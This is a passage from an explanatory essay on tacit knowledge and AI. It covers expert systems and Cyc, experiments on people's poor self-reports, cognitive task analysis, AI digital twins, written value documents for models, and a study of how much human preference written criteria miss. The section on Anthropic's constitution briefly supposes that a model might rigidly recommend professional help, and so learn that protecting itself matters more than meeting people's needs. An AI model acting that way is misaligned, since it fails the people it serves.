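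An experiment on training data would be more decisive. Researchers could remove every passage that states a certain fact, keep those that take it for granted, and train a model on the rest. If it still knew the fact, the model must have inferred it. This would be expensive with a large model but practical with a small one.

Collins came up with the nearest thing so far to an unpublished variant. He told ChatGPT that the doors in the Monty Hall problem were opaque but the goats had defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT answered perfectly, and he and Thorne admit that they are puzzled by how it did so. This was only one question, and Fraser's glass doors may have helped. Still, it is unlikely that anyone had written about the droppings, so the answer probably required some inference.

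Nobody can write the questions for these tests, or mark the answers, without being able to state the missing fact. The chemical company, for example, would not have known to ask a model about smells before it moved its operators into the control room.

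## Getting people to put their knowledge into words

The simplest way to give a machine knowledge that nobody has recorded is to ask people for it. AI researchers spent much of the 1970s and 1980s doing this. They built *expert systems*, programs that apply if-then rules taken from specialists. For example, a "knowledge engineer" would interview a doctor, turn the answers into rules, run the program on some cases, and ask the doctor what it had got wrong. Then they would change the rules and try again.

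The expert system MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to work out which bacteria were causing a severe infection and which antibiotics to give. In a blind comparison published in 1979, outside specialists rated its prescriptions at least as highly as those of Stanford's experts. Doctors never used MYCIN routinely, but the Digital Equipment Corporation relied for years on another expert system, XCON, to choose the parts for its customers' computers.

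Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of expert systems research, called the field's main difficulty the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". Interviews took a long time, specialists often couldn't say what rule they were following, and someone had to revise the rules whenever the work changed.

The programs also knew nothing outside their subject. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Douglas Lenat*, the founder of Cyc recalled that he and his colleagues at Stanford kept hitting the same "brick wall", with systems that did well at first and then failed for lack of common sense. A small set of rules might cover 99% of driving, he said, but not the day when a rubbish truck burst open in front of his car. He and his wife chose to drive over some bags from a fast-food restaurant rather than a large bag that might have contained anything. They relied on something no driving instructor would think to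 mention, that the restaurant's bags would hold only styrofoam and leftovers.

### Writing down common sense

Lenat's solution was to write down what everybody knows. Cyc, which he started in 1984, is a collection of general facts and rules in formal logic, from which a program can draw conclusions. One rule is that if someone turns a cup of coffee upside down, the coffee falls out.

Before starting, he asked about half a dozen eminent researchers how many rules it would take to cover what people expect a complete stranger to know. They used quite different methods, and all of them got about a million. One multiplied the number of words a fluent speaker knows by the number of facts needed for each word. Another worked out how many rules it would take to represent a short encyclopedia article about grebes, a kind of waterfowl, and multiplied by the number of articles. A third supposed that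 a child can commit perhaps one thing to long-term memory every 30 seconds, and counted up to the age of ten. (At that rate, a child awake for 16 hours a day would actually reach seven million.)

Lenat thought that writing a million rules would take one or two hundred person-years, or a few years with a large team. But Cyc turned out to need tens of millions of rules, and its staff spent about two thousand person-years on them. The extra work came from the number of rules, since the staff wrote them at least as fast as he had planned.

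The staff also needed ways to notice what they knew. They took almost any text and asked what its writer had assumed the reader already knew. If one sentence says that Fred Smith robbed a bank and the next that he was sentenced to 20 years in prison, the reader has to fill in the arrest, the trial and the verdict. The staff also read absurd headlines, such as one about a B-17 bomber landing on the moon, and asked themselves why they didn't believe them. When a tabloid reported sightings of an ageing Elvis and of his ghost in the same edition, they asked why the two stories couldn't both be true.

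These methods work well for finding relational knowledge, which people could state but overlook. They work less well for knowledge that isn't needed to follow a text, such as which of her files a particular translator would miss. Lenat said in the interview, nearly four decades into the project, that the common-sense part was almost finished and that most new rules concerned particular applications, like a hospital's procedures or clogged oil pipes. His claim is hard to check because nobody has a list of common sense to compare Cyc with.

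Today's assistants got their common sense from pretraining instead, although pretraining makes use of the same gaps in text.

### Why people are poor witnesses to their own judgement

Cyc's staff could check a rule about coffee cups by thinking about coffee cups, but people are less reliable when they explain their own choices. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), whose title reverses Polanyi's slogan.

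In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. About 40% chose the pair on the far right, and 12% chose the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, the shoppers talked about qualities like the knit or the weave. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, people give a cause that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would. They are often right, but only because the plausible cause is often the real one.

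The stocking experiment can't show how often people are wrong about their reasons, because it left them no good reason to give. A shopper might also have looked at the pairs from left to right and liked each one a little more than the last. The position would then have affected her through an impression she did notice. She could still report accurately which pair she preferred, even if she was wrong about why.

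The difference between a preference and the reason given for it matters a good deal for an AI that learns by asking. A shopping assistant that accepted the shopper's reason would look for the same knit next time and might buy her something she doesn't like. The translator can reliably tell an agent whether to delete her father's letters, but if she explains that she never deletes anything from her family, the agent may keep 4,000 forwarded jokes from her cousin.

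### Interviewing experts

Experts also leave steps out when they describe a skill, because after years of practice they perform those steps without thinking. When expert surgeons explained how to open an emergency airway through the neck, they omitted on average 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions that the procedure required. Prompting them raised the share of all steps they described from 44% to 66%.

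*Cognitive task analysis* is a family of methods for recovering what experts leave out. Global Cognition, a website on expertise, cites an overview that counted more than 100 of them. They vary a lot, but a typical analysis goes like this:

1. The researcher reads manuals and case reports and watches recordings, to learn enough to ask sensible questions.
2. She decides what form the results should take, such as a list of steps or a diagram of decisions.
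3. She observes experts at work and interviews them with a method suited to the task.
4. She analyses the transcripts, takes the results back to the experts, and gets them to settle their disagreements.
5. She turns the results into something people can use, such as a training course or a piece of software.

An interviewer might use the *critical decision method*, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, partly by interviewing fire commanders. The interviewer asks an expert about one difficult incident, rather than how she makes decisions in general, and goes over it with her several times. First the expert picks a case in which her own judgement made a difference and tells the story from beginning to end. The interviewer repeats it back, and together they make a timeline and mark each point where she might have done something else. He then asks, for each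 point, what she saw, heard or smelled, what she expected to happen, what she was trying to achieve, and what options she considered. Finally he asks what she would have done if some detail had been different, and where a beginner would have gone wrong.

Asking about a specific incident suits the kind of knowledge the chemical company lost when it moved its operators into a control room. An operator asked to list his working methods might never mention smells, but he might remember one if asked what first made him suspicious on the night a pump failed. He could still misremember, and his account of why he acted may be no more accurate than the shoppers'.

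There is fairly good evidence from surgery that such interviews help. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* reports a study in which ten trauma surgeons described how to perform an emergency shunt. Four described it from memory, five with visual aids and surgical instruments to hand, and one, chosen at random, in a cognitive task analysis interview. The unaided surgeons left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. The interview produced a more accurate and complete description than the free recall of several surgeons, but one interview is very little evidence.

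Cognitive task analysis can produce a lot of material. *Dissecting cardiac surgery* describes interviews in which nine experts watched video clips of coronary bypass operations to jog their memories. The researchers identified 137 distinct mental processes, including 33 decisions, 43 pitfalls and 38 strategies. Militello (2026), looking back on more than 30 years of research, describes a simplified version of the method for people with no training in psychology, and a project that used cognitive task analysis to teach people to recognize sepsis.

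The omission rates depend on a list of necessary steps that also comes from experts. If every surgeon did something useful that none of them had noticed, the list would leave it out and nobody would count it as an omission. Such a list would have left out the laser builders' short leads for the same reason.

### The bread machine

The best-known claim that developers have built a craftsman's tacit knowledge into a machine concerns a home bread maker. In *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), the management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi recount that the first prototype made disappointing bread. A master baker couldn't tell the developers what they needed to know, so one of them became his apprentice. She noticed that he was twisting the dough as well as stretching it. According to Nonaka and Takeuchi, this was the secret of tasty bread, and the team then built a machine that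 could make it. In the book's terms, she acquired his tacit knowledge by working beside him, and the team then made it explicit.

Gourlay, in *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, doubts that the twist explains the success. The story sometimes describes the problem as taste and sometimes as kneading. He says taste depends on the ingredients, how the dough matures and the baking, but not on kneading. If taste was the problem, one of the many other changes during development may have solved it, in which case the developers credited the wrong cause, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did.

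If kneading was the problem, the apprentice's observation may well have helped. But Gourlay argues that even then the team changed the task into one a machine could do, rather than putting the baker's skill into the machine. Engineers achieved flight in a similar way, without copying how birds fly.

For *The bread-making machine*, Collins and Ribeiro (2007) made bread with and without a machine and compared the actions involved. They found that the machine mimics only the mechanical side of a few of those actions. The rest of its success depends on help from people that a master baker doesn't need, such as the owner finding suitable flour and judging the finished loaf. They call the machine a "social prosthesis" that works because people have rearranged the world around it.

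They are persuasive about where the judgement lies, but the apprentice did learn something the baker hadn't been able to tell anyone, and she could express it in one word. That word helped engineers who were already working on dough, though it wouldn't have made any of them a baker.

The machine's success therefore doesn't show that it contains the baker's knowledge. The same may be true of an AI agent that performs well in an office. If its users quietly fix its mistakes and never give it the awkward jobs, it will seem to understand more than it does, and this may become clear only when it works unattended.

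### Language models as interviewers

Cognitive task analysis needs a trained interviewer, so it is too expensive a way to find out how one person wants her files organised. A language model can interview her for much less. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced *generative active task elicitation*, in which a model asks the user open questions instead of waiting for instructions. The method is meant for people who have only a vague idea of what they want. In the experiments, people often gave more useful information this way than by writing a prompt or labelling examples, and they said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. An agent could ask the translator, for instance, whether any of her old files are irreplaceable.

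*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a long interview reveals about a person. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects from their childhood to their views on society. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer survey questions as that person would. Researchers call such a simulation a *digital twin* or, in *Who are you?* (2026), an AI *clone*.

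The participants answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered it again two weeks later. Their second answers matched their first only 79.5% of the time, so even a perfect model of a person could hardly be expected to match every answer. Park and colleagues therefore used a ratio, which *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls normalised accuracy:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{how often the model matches the person}}{\text{how often the person matches themselves two weeks later}}$$

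The first version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. This is easy to misread as the share of questions that the model got right, but it was this ratio. The latest version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The last column here divides its average accuracies by 79.5%:

| Source of the answers | Matches the person's first answers | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
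| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given a short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The ratio makes the results look better than they are, since anyone can score 75% by giving the most common answer to every question. But the interviews clearly helped. Two hours of questions added about ten percentage points, whereas a paragraph people wrote about themselves gave the model almost no useful information. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, which reduced accuracy only to 67.1%.

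The model could also use what people had implied without saying. In the interviews, people stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

The interviews did not help the model predict what people did when money was at stake. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographic facts alone and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when they have something to gain or lose. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's argument that people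 often cannot accurately report what drives their behavior.

After collecting the data, three of the study's authors co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of this kind. An independent test was less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes. They scored each twin's answer by how close it came to the person's own, so a twin that answered 6 on a seven-point scale when the person had answered 5 scored 0.833.

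| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers made the twins slightly better at telling people apart but hardly any better at predicting each person's exact answers. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their backgrounds may predict 3 for both, while their twins predict 3 and 5. The twins put the two people in the right order, but each prediction is off by one point, just like the model's. The twins were also less accurate for people with less education or income, and they tended to give the right answer to factual questions that their humans got wrong.

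Peng and colleagues had found that their twins' answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. Park and colleagues later checked their data for the same problem and did not find it. Their twins built from interviews and surveys agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the uninformed model 64%. Park and colleagues used a newer model, which may explain some of the difference, although Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro without getting better results. The choice of questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues mostly predicted general attitudes from conversations and surveys about similar subjects, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, such as whether people would apply for a job when an algorithm did the hiring.

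Other recent work has had similar results. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), twins reproduced people's broad profiles but made decisions more like *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory, than like humans. The subtitle of *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) is "Interviews Elicit Traits, Not Decision Policies". For example, an interview may show that a woman is generous, but not whether she would lend her brother money again.

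Answers also go out of date. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compared the members of a survey panel with AI twins of them on nearly 300 questions, and the twins' estimates were wrong by 12 percentage points on average. Pew's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that the twins put President Trump's approval at 46% in both January and April 2026, while the real figure fell from 37% to 34%. The twins' answers also varied too little. In Pew's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of the twins answered that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, a view that only 42% of Americans held.

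An AI agent that could ask the person would therefore take a risk by consulting a twin instead. A twin might help the agent decide which questions to ask, but the translator's own answer about her letters is worth more than a prediction based on what she told an interviewer last year.

### Written statements of values

Developers also try to put into words how a model should treat everyone. Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, from 2023, was a list of separate principles. The January 2026 version is closer to a long essay and mostly explains the reasons for its guidance. It generally relies on good judgement rather than strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties, for cases where a mistake would be so harmful that predictability matters more than case-by-case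 judgement.

One of its examples is a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional subject. If a model learned to follow this rule even when it didn't help the person, it might also learn that protecting itself matters more than meeting people's needs. A bad rule could then affect the model's behaviour in situations the rule doesn't cover.

The constitution uses words like "good" and "wise" in their ordinary sense and doesn't try to define them. It says that Anthropic cares more about whether Claude acts ethically in practice than about its moral theories, since many people with no interest in theory handle moral situations well. It also asks Claude to take moral intuitions seriously even when nobody can justify them systematically. Most of this is consistent with Ryle's views.

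OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, reads more like a rulebook. It ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's rules above those of developers who build products on its models, and developers' instructions above users'. But many of its entries are only defaults, which users can change explicitly or through context. It tells the model to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter. It also illustrates many principles with a sample request, a good reply and a bad one, which can convey a difference in tone that would be hard to describe.

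A model still has to identify what makes the good reply good and recognise when a new case is similar. Wittgenstein raised this difficulty about continuing a series, and more examples reduce it but don't remove it. Both documents can leave out most of what Lenat's staff wrote down, because pretraining has supplied it.

This makes the documents much shorter than Cyc, but also harder to check. If a model has picked up a slightly wrong idea of kindness, telling it to be kind won't correct the error, and its developers may not notice until it treats somebody badly. They can then add a sentence about that case, much as a knowledge engineer would have added a rule. Unlike a rule in MYCIN, the new sentence may also change how the model handles cases that nobody mentioned, but the developers have to test the model to find out which ones.

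## How much of human judgement written criteria miss

Nobody can tell how much a constitution or a rubric leaves out just by reading it. Researchers can get some idea by checking how well the written criteria predict choices people have already made. If a model trained directly on the same choices predicts them better, people were probably responding to something the criteria don't capture.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, an October 2026 preprint by Alexander Spangher and colleagues, calls this difference the *articulability gap*. Their dataset has 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements, which they turned into 42 prediction tasks in coding, maths, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements are decisions people had made for their own purposes, not opinions the researchers asked for. Examples include accepting a paper at a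 conference, putting an article on a news site's homepage, and upvoting a joke on Reddit.

The number of judgements is less impressive than it sounds, because about 219 million of them are reactions to news organisations' tweets and another 76 million are upvotes on jokes. The comparisons between tasks use only the 28 tasks for which the researchers had all the necessary predictors.

### Programs, criteria and a model trained on choices

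Spangher and colleagues compared three ways of predicting each kind of judgement:

- **Programs** check the text automatically. For a proposed change to some software, a program can check whether tests that used to fail now pass.
- **Written criteria** add standards that someone has put into words, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles. A language model scores the text on each criterion, and a second model learns how much weight each score should get.
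- **The full model** is a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, that the researchers trained on the texts and people's choices. In one version it also sees the scores on the criteria. They report whichever version did better, which slightly favours the full model.

Language models did most of the work of finding criteria. In one method, a language model looks at texts and people's verdicts on them, then suggests criteria that separate the good texts from the bad. It then looks at the texts its criteria got wrong and suggests more. The researchers also used 53,413 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules, but no expert wrote a rubric for the study.

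People's actual choices helped to select and weight the written criteria, an advantage that most rubrics lack. A rubric that a developer wrote in an afternoon would probably miss more of human judgement.

The researchers measured accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text that people preferred than to a randomly chosen text that they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor gets 1.

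On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, for example, users write short stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. Programs predicted these votes with an AUC of 0.609, written criteria with 0.665, and the full model with 0.792. Out of 100 pairs of stories, the full model would put about 79 in the right order and the criteria 66 or 67, while a coin would manage 50. As a share of what the full model adds to guessing, the criteria recover

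$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} = \frac{0.165}{0.292} \approx 57\%.$$

The articulability gap is the other 43% of what the full model can predict, not of everything readers respond to. The full model still gets about one pair in five wrong, and those mistakes may reflect further unstated taste, individual quirks or luck.

### Results by field

These are results for one task in each field, with the last column worked out in the same way:

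| Field | What people decided | Programs | Written criteria | Full model | Share the criteria recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Upvotes on short stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Academia | Citations of a paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Maths | Votes on answers to questions | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Humour | Upvotes on jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Journalism | Most-read BBC articles | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
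| Law and policy | Whether an agency responded to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Coding | Which answer the person asking accepted | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |

Across 19 tasks the researchers examined more closely, the gap averaged about 39% for academic papers and fiction, and between 11% and 15% in the other fields. Developers often use programs alone to reward models for maths and coding, but in the two examples here, programs recover only about half of what the full model can predict. Checks on whether a maths answer was correct barely predicted which answer the person asking would accept.

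Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words, so the result for jokes surprised them. Two of the strongest criteria were whether people would want to share the joke and whether it misled them before a reveal. But "people would want to share it" doesn't explain much. A language model can apply this criterion because it has read many jokes. Someone who had never heard a joke wouldn't know how to apply it, just as Ryle's chess player didn't know how to apply maxims. The researchers accept that what counts as articulable depends on the judge, so the 85% measures how much words can convey to a reader who already knows a lot about jokes.

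Jokes may also be easier to judge by stated criteria because they are short. In the tasks based on crowd votes, the texts ranged from jokes of about 15 words to stories of about 600, and the gap was larger for longer texts. There were only six such tasks, so this could easily be a coincidence.

The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks. This fits Collins's claim that communities hold knowledge that nobody has spelled out. But the relationship explains only about 15% of the variation between tasks, and according to an appendix it mostly reflects the difference between kinds of judgement. Crowds also differ from editors in ways other than size. For example, an editor may have to defend her choice, and so may prefer reasons she can state.

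Some of what written criteria seem to miss may be disagreement between groups. The largest gap in the study was for moderators' decisions to remove posts from four Reddit communities devoted to longer writing, where the criteria scored 0.606 and the full model 0.889. With separate weights for each community, the same criteria scored between 0.70 and 0.84. The communities enforced different norms, which one set of weights couldn't fit. Separate weights did not close the gap in eight other tasks that the researchers divided by topic, genre or government agency.

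### Could something else explain the gap?

The researchers might have failed to think of the right criteria. For the stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at about 0.668. To estimate the value of criteria that nobody had proposed, they adapted capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals or species they haven't seen. If the latest round of proposals raised the AUC by $G$, and a fraction $\mu$ of those proposals were new, the undiscovered criteria should add at most about

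$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

If the last round of the search added 0.004 and 60% of its proposals were new, further searching should add no more than about 0.006. This assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first, so a very valuable criterion found late could prove it wrong. The researchers calculated this bound for only ten tasks, and it was sometimes large. For press releases that news outlets picked up, the bound was 0.130 and the gap was only 0.025, so better criteria might close the gap completely.

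A better judge might also get more out of the same criteria. Trying seven language models as judges changed the AUC by at most 0.031. Rewriting the instructions to suit each judge raised it by up to 0.05 for decisions on whether to accept conference papers, but the criteria still reached only 0.694, compared with 0.777 for the full model.

Another test counts against the idea that only training on people's choices could supply what the criteria missed. The researchers asked the judge directly whether a paper would be highly cited, without giving it any criteria. Its answers alone had an AUC of 0.835, and combining them with the criteria raised this to 0.868, close to the full model's 0.888. The judge may have recognised famous papers from its pretraining, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't put any standard into words, as Spangher and colleagues point out. Still, the result suggests that pretraining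 had already given the judge much of what the criteria missed about citations. For stories, asking directly did worse than using the criteria.

Several other methods of combining the scores, including neural networks, did no better on new texts, so the gap probably wasn't caused by a poor method of combining them. The researchers also tried to reconstruct the full model's scores for stories from the criteria. The part they couldn't reconstruct accounted for 85% of the gap, so the full model was using information that the criteria didn't contain.

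The full model may have been exploiting cues unrelated to quality, which is harder to rule out. The researchers looked for such cues by scrambling the words of a text, comparing texts that shared a suspicious feature, and having a language model decide whether a feature measured quality or only circumstances. They tested these methods by adding a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones. The methods detected the mark, even when a criterion described it as a clever typographic ending.

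For the stories, the researchers removed everything in the full model's score that 70 suspicious features could predict with a linear formula. Its AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above that of the criteria. Across 13 tasks, however, the corrected model stayed ahead of the criteria in only three, and in one of those by just 0.005. The researchers call the other ten results uninformative because the correction also removes real quality. For example, a better story might also be longer, and correcting for length would remove some of the credit it deserves. The objection is fair, but the gap in those ten tasks is still much less certain than the main results suggest.

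In the story example, the time a story was posted and its position in the thread predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model did from the story's text. The full model's predictions may also partly reflect timing, since writers who hurry to reply first may write differently. When the researchers compared stories posted at similar points, the gap between the full model and the criteria shrank by about 30%, so the criteria probably recover somewhat more than 57% of the preference for the writing itself.

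They also tested whether what the criteria missed about the stories could be put into words. A language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without knowing how popular it was, and the researchers trained a new model on the descriptions and the votes. The new model reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the same stories in full. The descriptions preserved 77% of the full-story model's advantage over the criteria.

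So most of what the criteria missed would fit in a short description of each story, but nobody had managed to write down a general standard for telling which descriptions readers would like. The son in Yudkowsky's story about the burning building had a similar difficulty specifying his wish.

Spangher and colleagues tested many other explanations for the gap, but they do not claim that it is tacit knowledge. Ruling out alternatives doesn't show that the model learned what people know, or that people couldn't have stated it. A rubric written by someone with years of experience in a field might capture more than the researchers' automatic search did.

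### What gets chosen when criteria do the choosing

The researchers tested whether the gap affects decisions by using cases where people had picked some texts from a group, such as one answer from several on a website. They compared how often the text each predictor ranked highest was among those people had picked. The full model did better in 13 of 16 tasks. Its advantage was 17 percentage points for highly cited papers, 11 for accepted papers and 6 for stories.

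Choosing answers by the criteria can work badly even when the gap in AUC is small. For maths answers, the gap was smaller for the answer the asker accepted than for the answers with the most votes. But the loss from relying on the criteria was nearly 7 percentage points for accepted answers and only about 1 for the most-voted ones. When candidates are close in quality, a small error can change which one ranks first.

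The researchers then had language models write new responses to prompts, added the human responses, and ranked them all with both predictors. On average, the full model's top response was at about the 70th percentile in the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top response was only at about the 60th percentile in the full model's. In one set of 22 stories about a necromancer, the criteria's top story was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and had plenty of escalation. The full model's top story was a first-person account with no dialogue and a distinctive voice. Each predictor ranked the other's top story around tenth.

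The asymmetry makes sense if the full model captures most of what the criteria reward, while the criteria miss some of what the model has learned. Spangher and colleagues compare it to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim for it. On this interpretation, optimising for stated criteria gradually loses the preferences nobody stated, much as the theorem about omitted attributes predicts.

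The evidence for this is still indirect. No readers said which of the new stories they preferred, so both predictors could be wrong about them. The researchers also used the predictors only to select among finished texts, not as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model changes its behaviour to earn a higher score. Training could make the loss much worse, or the two rewards could produce similar models.

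### Rubrics and learned rewards

Other researchers have compared rubrics with rewards learned from people's choices, usually by testing how often a reward model picks the better of two AI answers. According to *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), models that learn to give each answer a single score lead two standard benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. But their scores are hard to explain, and superficial features of an answer can sway them. A rubric at least lets a developer see which criterion an answer failed.

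The results of such comparisons depend on the test. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a rubric-based model called Rubric-ARM-8B averaged 66.3% across a set of benchmarks. Two models about four times its size, which the paper classes as reasoning models rather than rubric-based ones, averaged 65.8% and 65.6%. The larger models still came first on three of the benchmarks. The paper's own rubric method had the highest average, 69.1%, but other groups would need to repeat that result.

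Many rubric systems also learn from choices, so these comparisons don't cleanly separate written criteria from learned judgement. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes Rubric-ARM, which has one part that writes criteria and another that applies them. Its developers train both parts on pairs of answers with a recorded preference between them. If the part that applies the criteria learns something about people's taste that they don't mention, the system's success isn't due to the written criteria alone.

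Learning from people's choices can also improve the criteria themselves. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained models to write a rubric for each research question. The rubrics predicted about 61% of human preferences between new reports when training rewarded rubrics that a language model judged to be good, and nearly 65% when it rewarded rubrics that agreed with human choices. People's choices evidently contained standards that the language model didn't reward, although the trained model could put some of them into words.

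*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that rubrics brought language-model judges of every size it tested closer to human preferences, and that they helped the smaller models most. Rubrics worked better when their writer could consult a reference answer. But rubrics can also mislead a judge, so *C2* (2026) trains reward models on both helpful and misleading ones. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way did as well on average as a standard reward model given rubrics from a model four times larger.

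None of these comparisons measures what the best possible criteria would miss, so they can't confirm the size of the articulability gap. They do suggest that a developer may do better with both rubrics and learned rewards than with either alone.

### The judgements have to be on record

The full model needed many examples. A model trained on only the text of 6,000 stories reached an AUC of 0.714, which was already better than the criteria. The AUC rose to 0.787 with 24,000 stories and 0.802 with nearly 77,000. This counts against premise 4 where many people have left a record of their choices, because a machine can learn something from those choices that the best available criteria leave out.

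What a model learns can go out of date. When Spangher and colleagues trained a model only on jokes from before 2019 and tested it on jokes from 2019 and 2020, its advantage over the written criteria fell from 0.060 to 0.007. The criteria predicted the later votes as well as before. Similar tests on conference papers and BBC articles found little decline, so fashions in humour may change unusually fast.

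Votes also show what people liked, which may not be what was good for them. Because every judgement in the study came from recorded data, the study doesn't show whether a machine could learn judgements that leave no record. Readers of r/WritingPrompts have voted on tens of thousands of stories, but nobody has recorded thousands of cases of a daughter deciding whether to ask her father for money.

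## Learning from choices and demonstrations

Someone who can't explain a skill can often still show it. A cook who can't say how she knows a quiche is done can let an apprentice watch her take twenty out of the oven. An essay on the blog Nintil proposes that a large library of such examples could pass on a good deal of tacit skill without a teacher present. The proposal concerns human learners and is still a hypothesis. It also depends on the skill producing something visible, since a video of someone meditating wouldn't teach much about how to meditate.

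Machines can learn from people's demonstrations and choices in several ways. In *imitation learning*, a machine copies what people did. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, it tries to work out what they were aiming at, then finds its own way to achieve it. In *preference learning*, people say which of two attempts they like better, without having to perform the task themselves.

### Polanyi's revenge

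Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell once looked like a limit on computers. Programmers had to write down every step, so a computer could apparently do only what somebody could state. The early history of AI fitted this quite well. In *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge* (Communications of the ACM, 2021), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati recalls that computers could play chess and run expert systems long before they were any good at recognising faces, which is almost the reverse of the order in which babies develop.

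With neural networks, developers no longer had to state the steps. They show a network thousands of photographs that people have labelled "cat" or "not cat", and a training algorithm adjusts the network's numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The labellers have to recognise a cat but don't have to say how they do it. Kambhampati notes that this began to work for perception only after the internet had made labelled examples plentiful.

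Kambhampati uses "Polanyi's revenge" to mean that AI researchers then went too far the other way and refused explicit knowledge that people were willing to give them. He had heard of companies turning their standard procedures into training data so that a system could learn them from the data. Other researchers had a system learn to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle has simple rules. He compares this to a new employee who won't listen to advice about how the company works and insists on finding out by watching.

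Language models have since weakened part of this complaint, because anyone can give them a rule in plain words. But one of his examples shows why it still matters what a machine learns without being told. The marks that surgeons draw next to harmless moles easily misled a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma, although a dermatologist could have explained in one sentence that the ink doesn't matter.

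### Can a language model have tacit knowledge?

A network may give the right answers by relying on a clue that happens to accompany them. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark, because every horse photograph in its training set had one. She argues that language models can go beyond such clues and have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990.

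According to Davies, a system has *tacit* knowledge of a rule if something inside it that corresponds to the rule produces the behaviour, but nobody can simply read the rule off. Davies meant this to fall between explicit knowledge, where a programmer could read the rule in the program's code or database, and merely behaving as the rule describes. A network that tells cats from dogs may behave as if it followed a rule about pointed ears, but its behaviour may fit a rule about slit pupils just as well.

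He set three conditions. Budding illustrates them with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs mean something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
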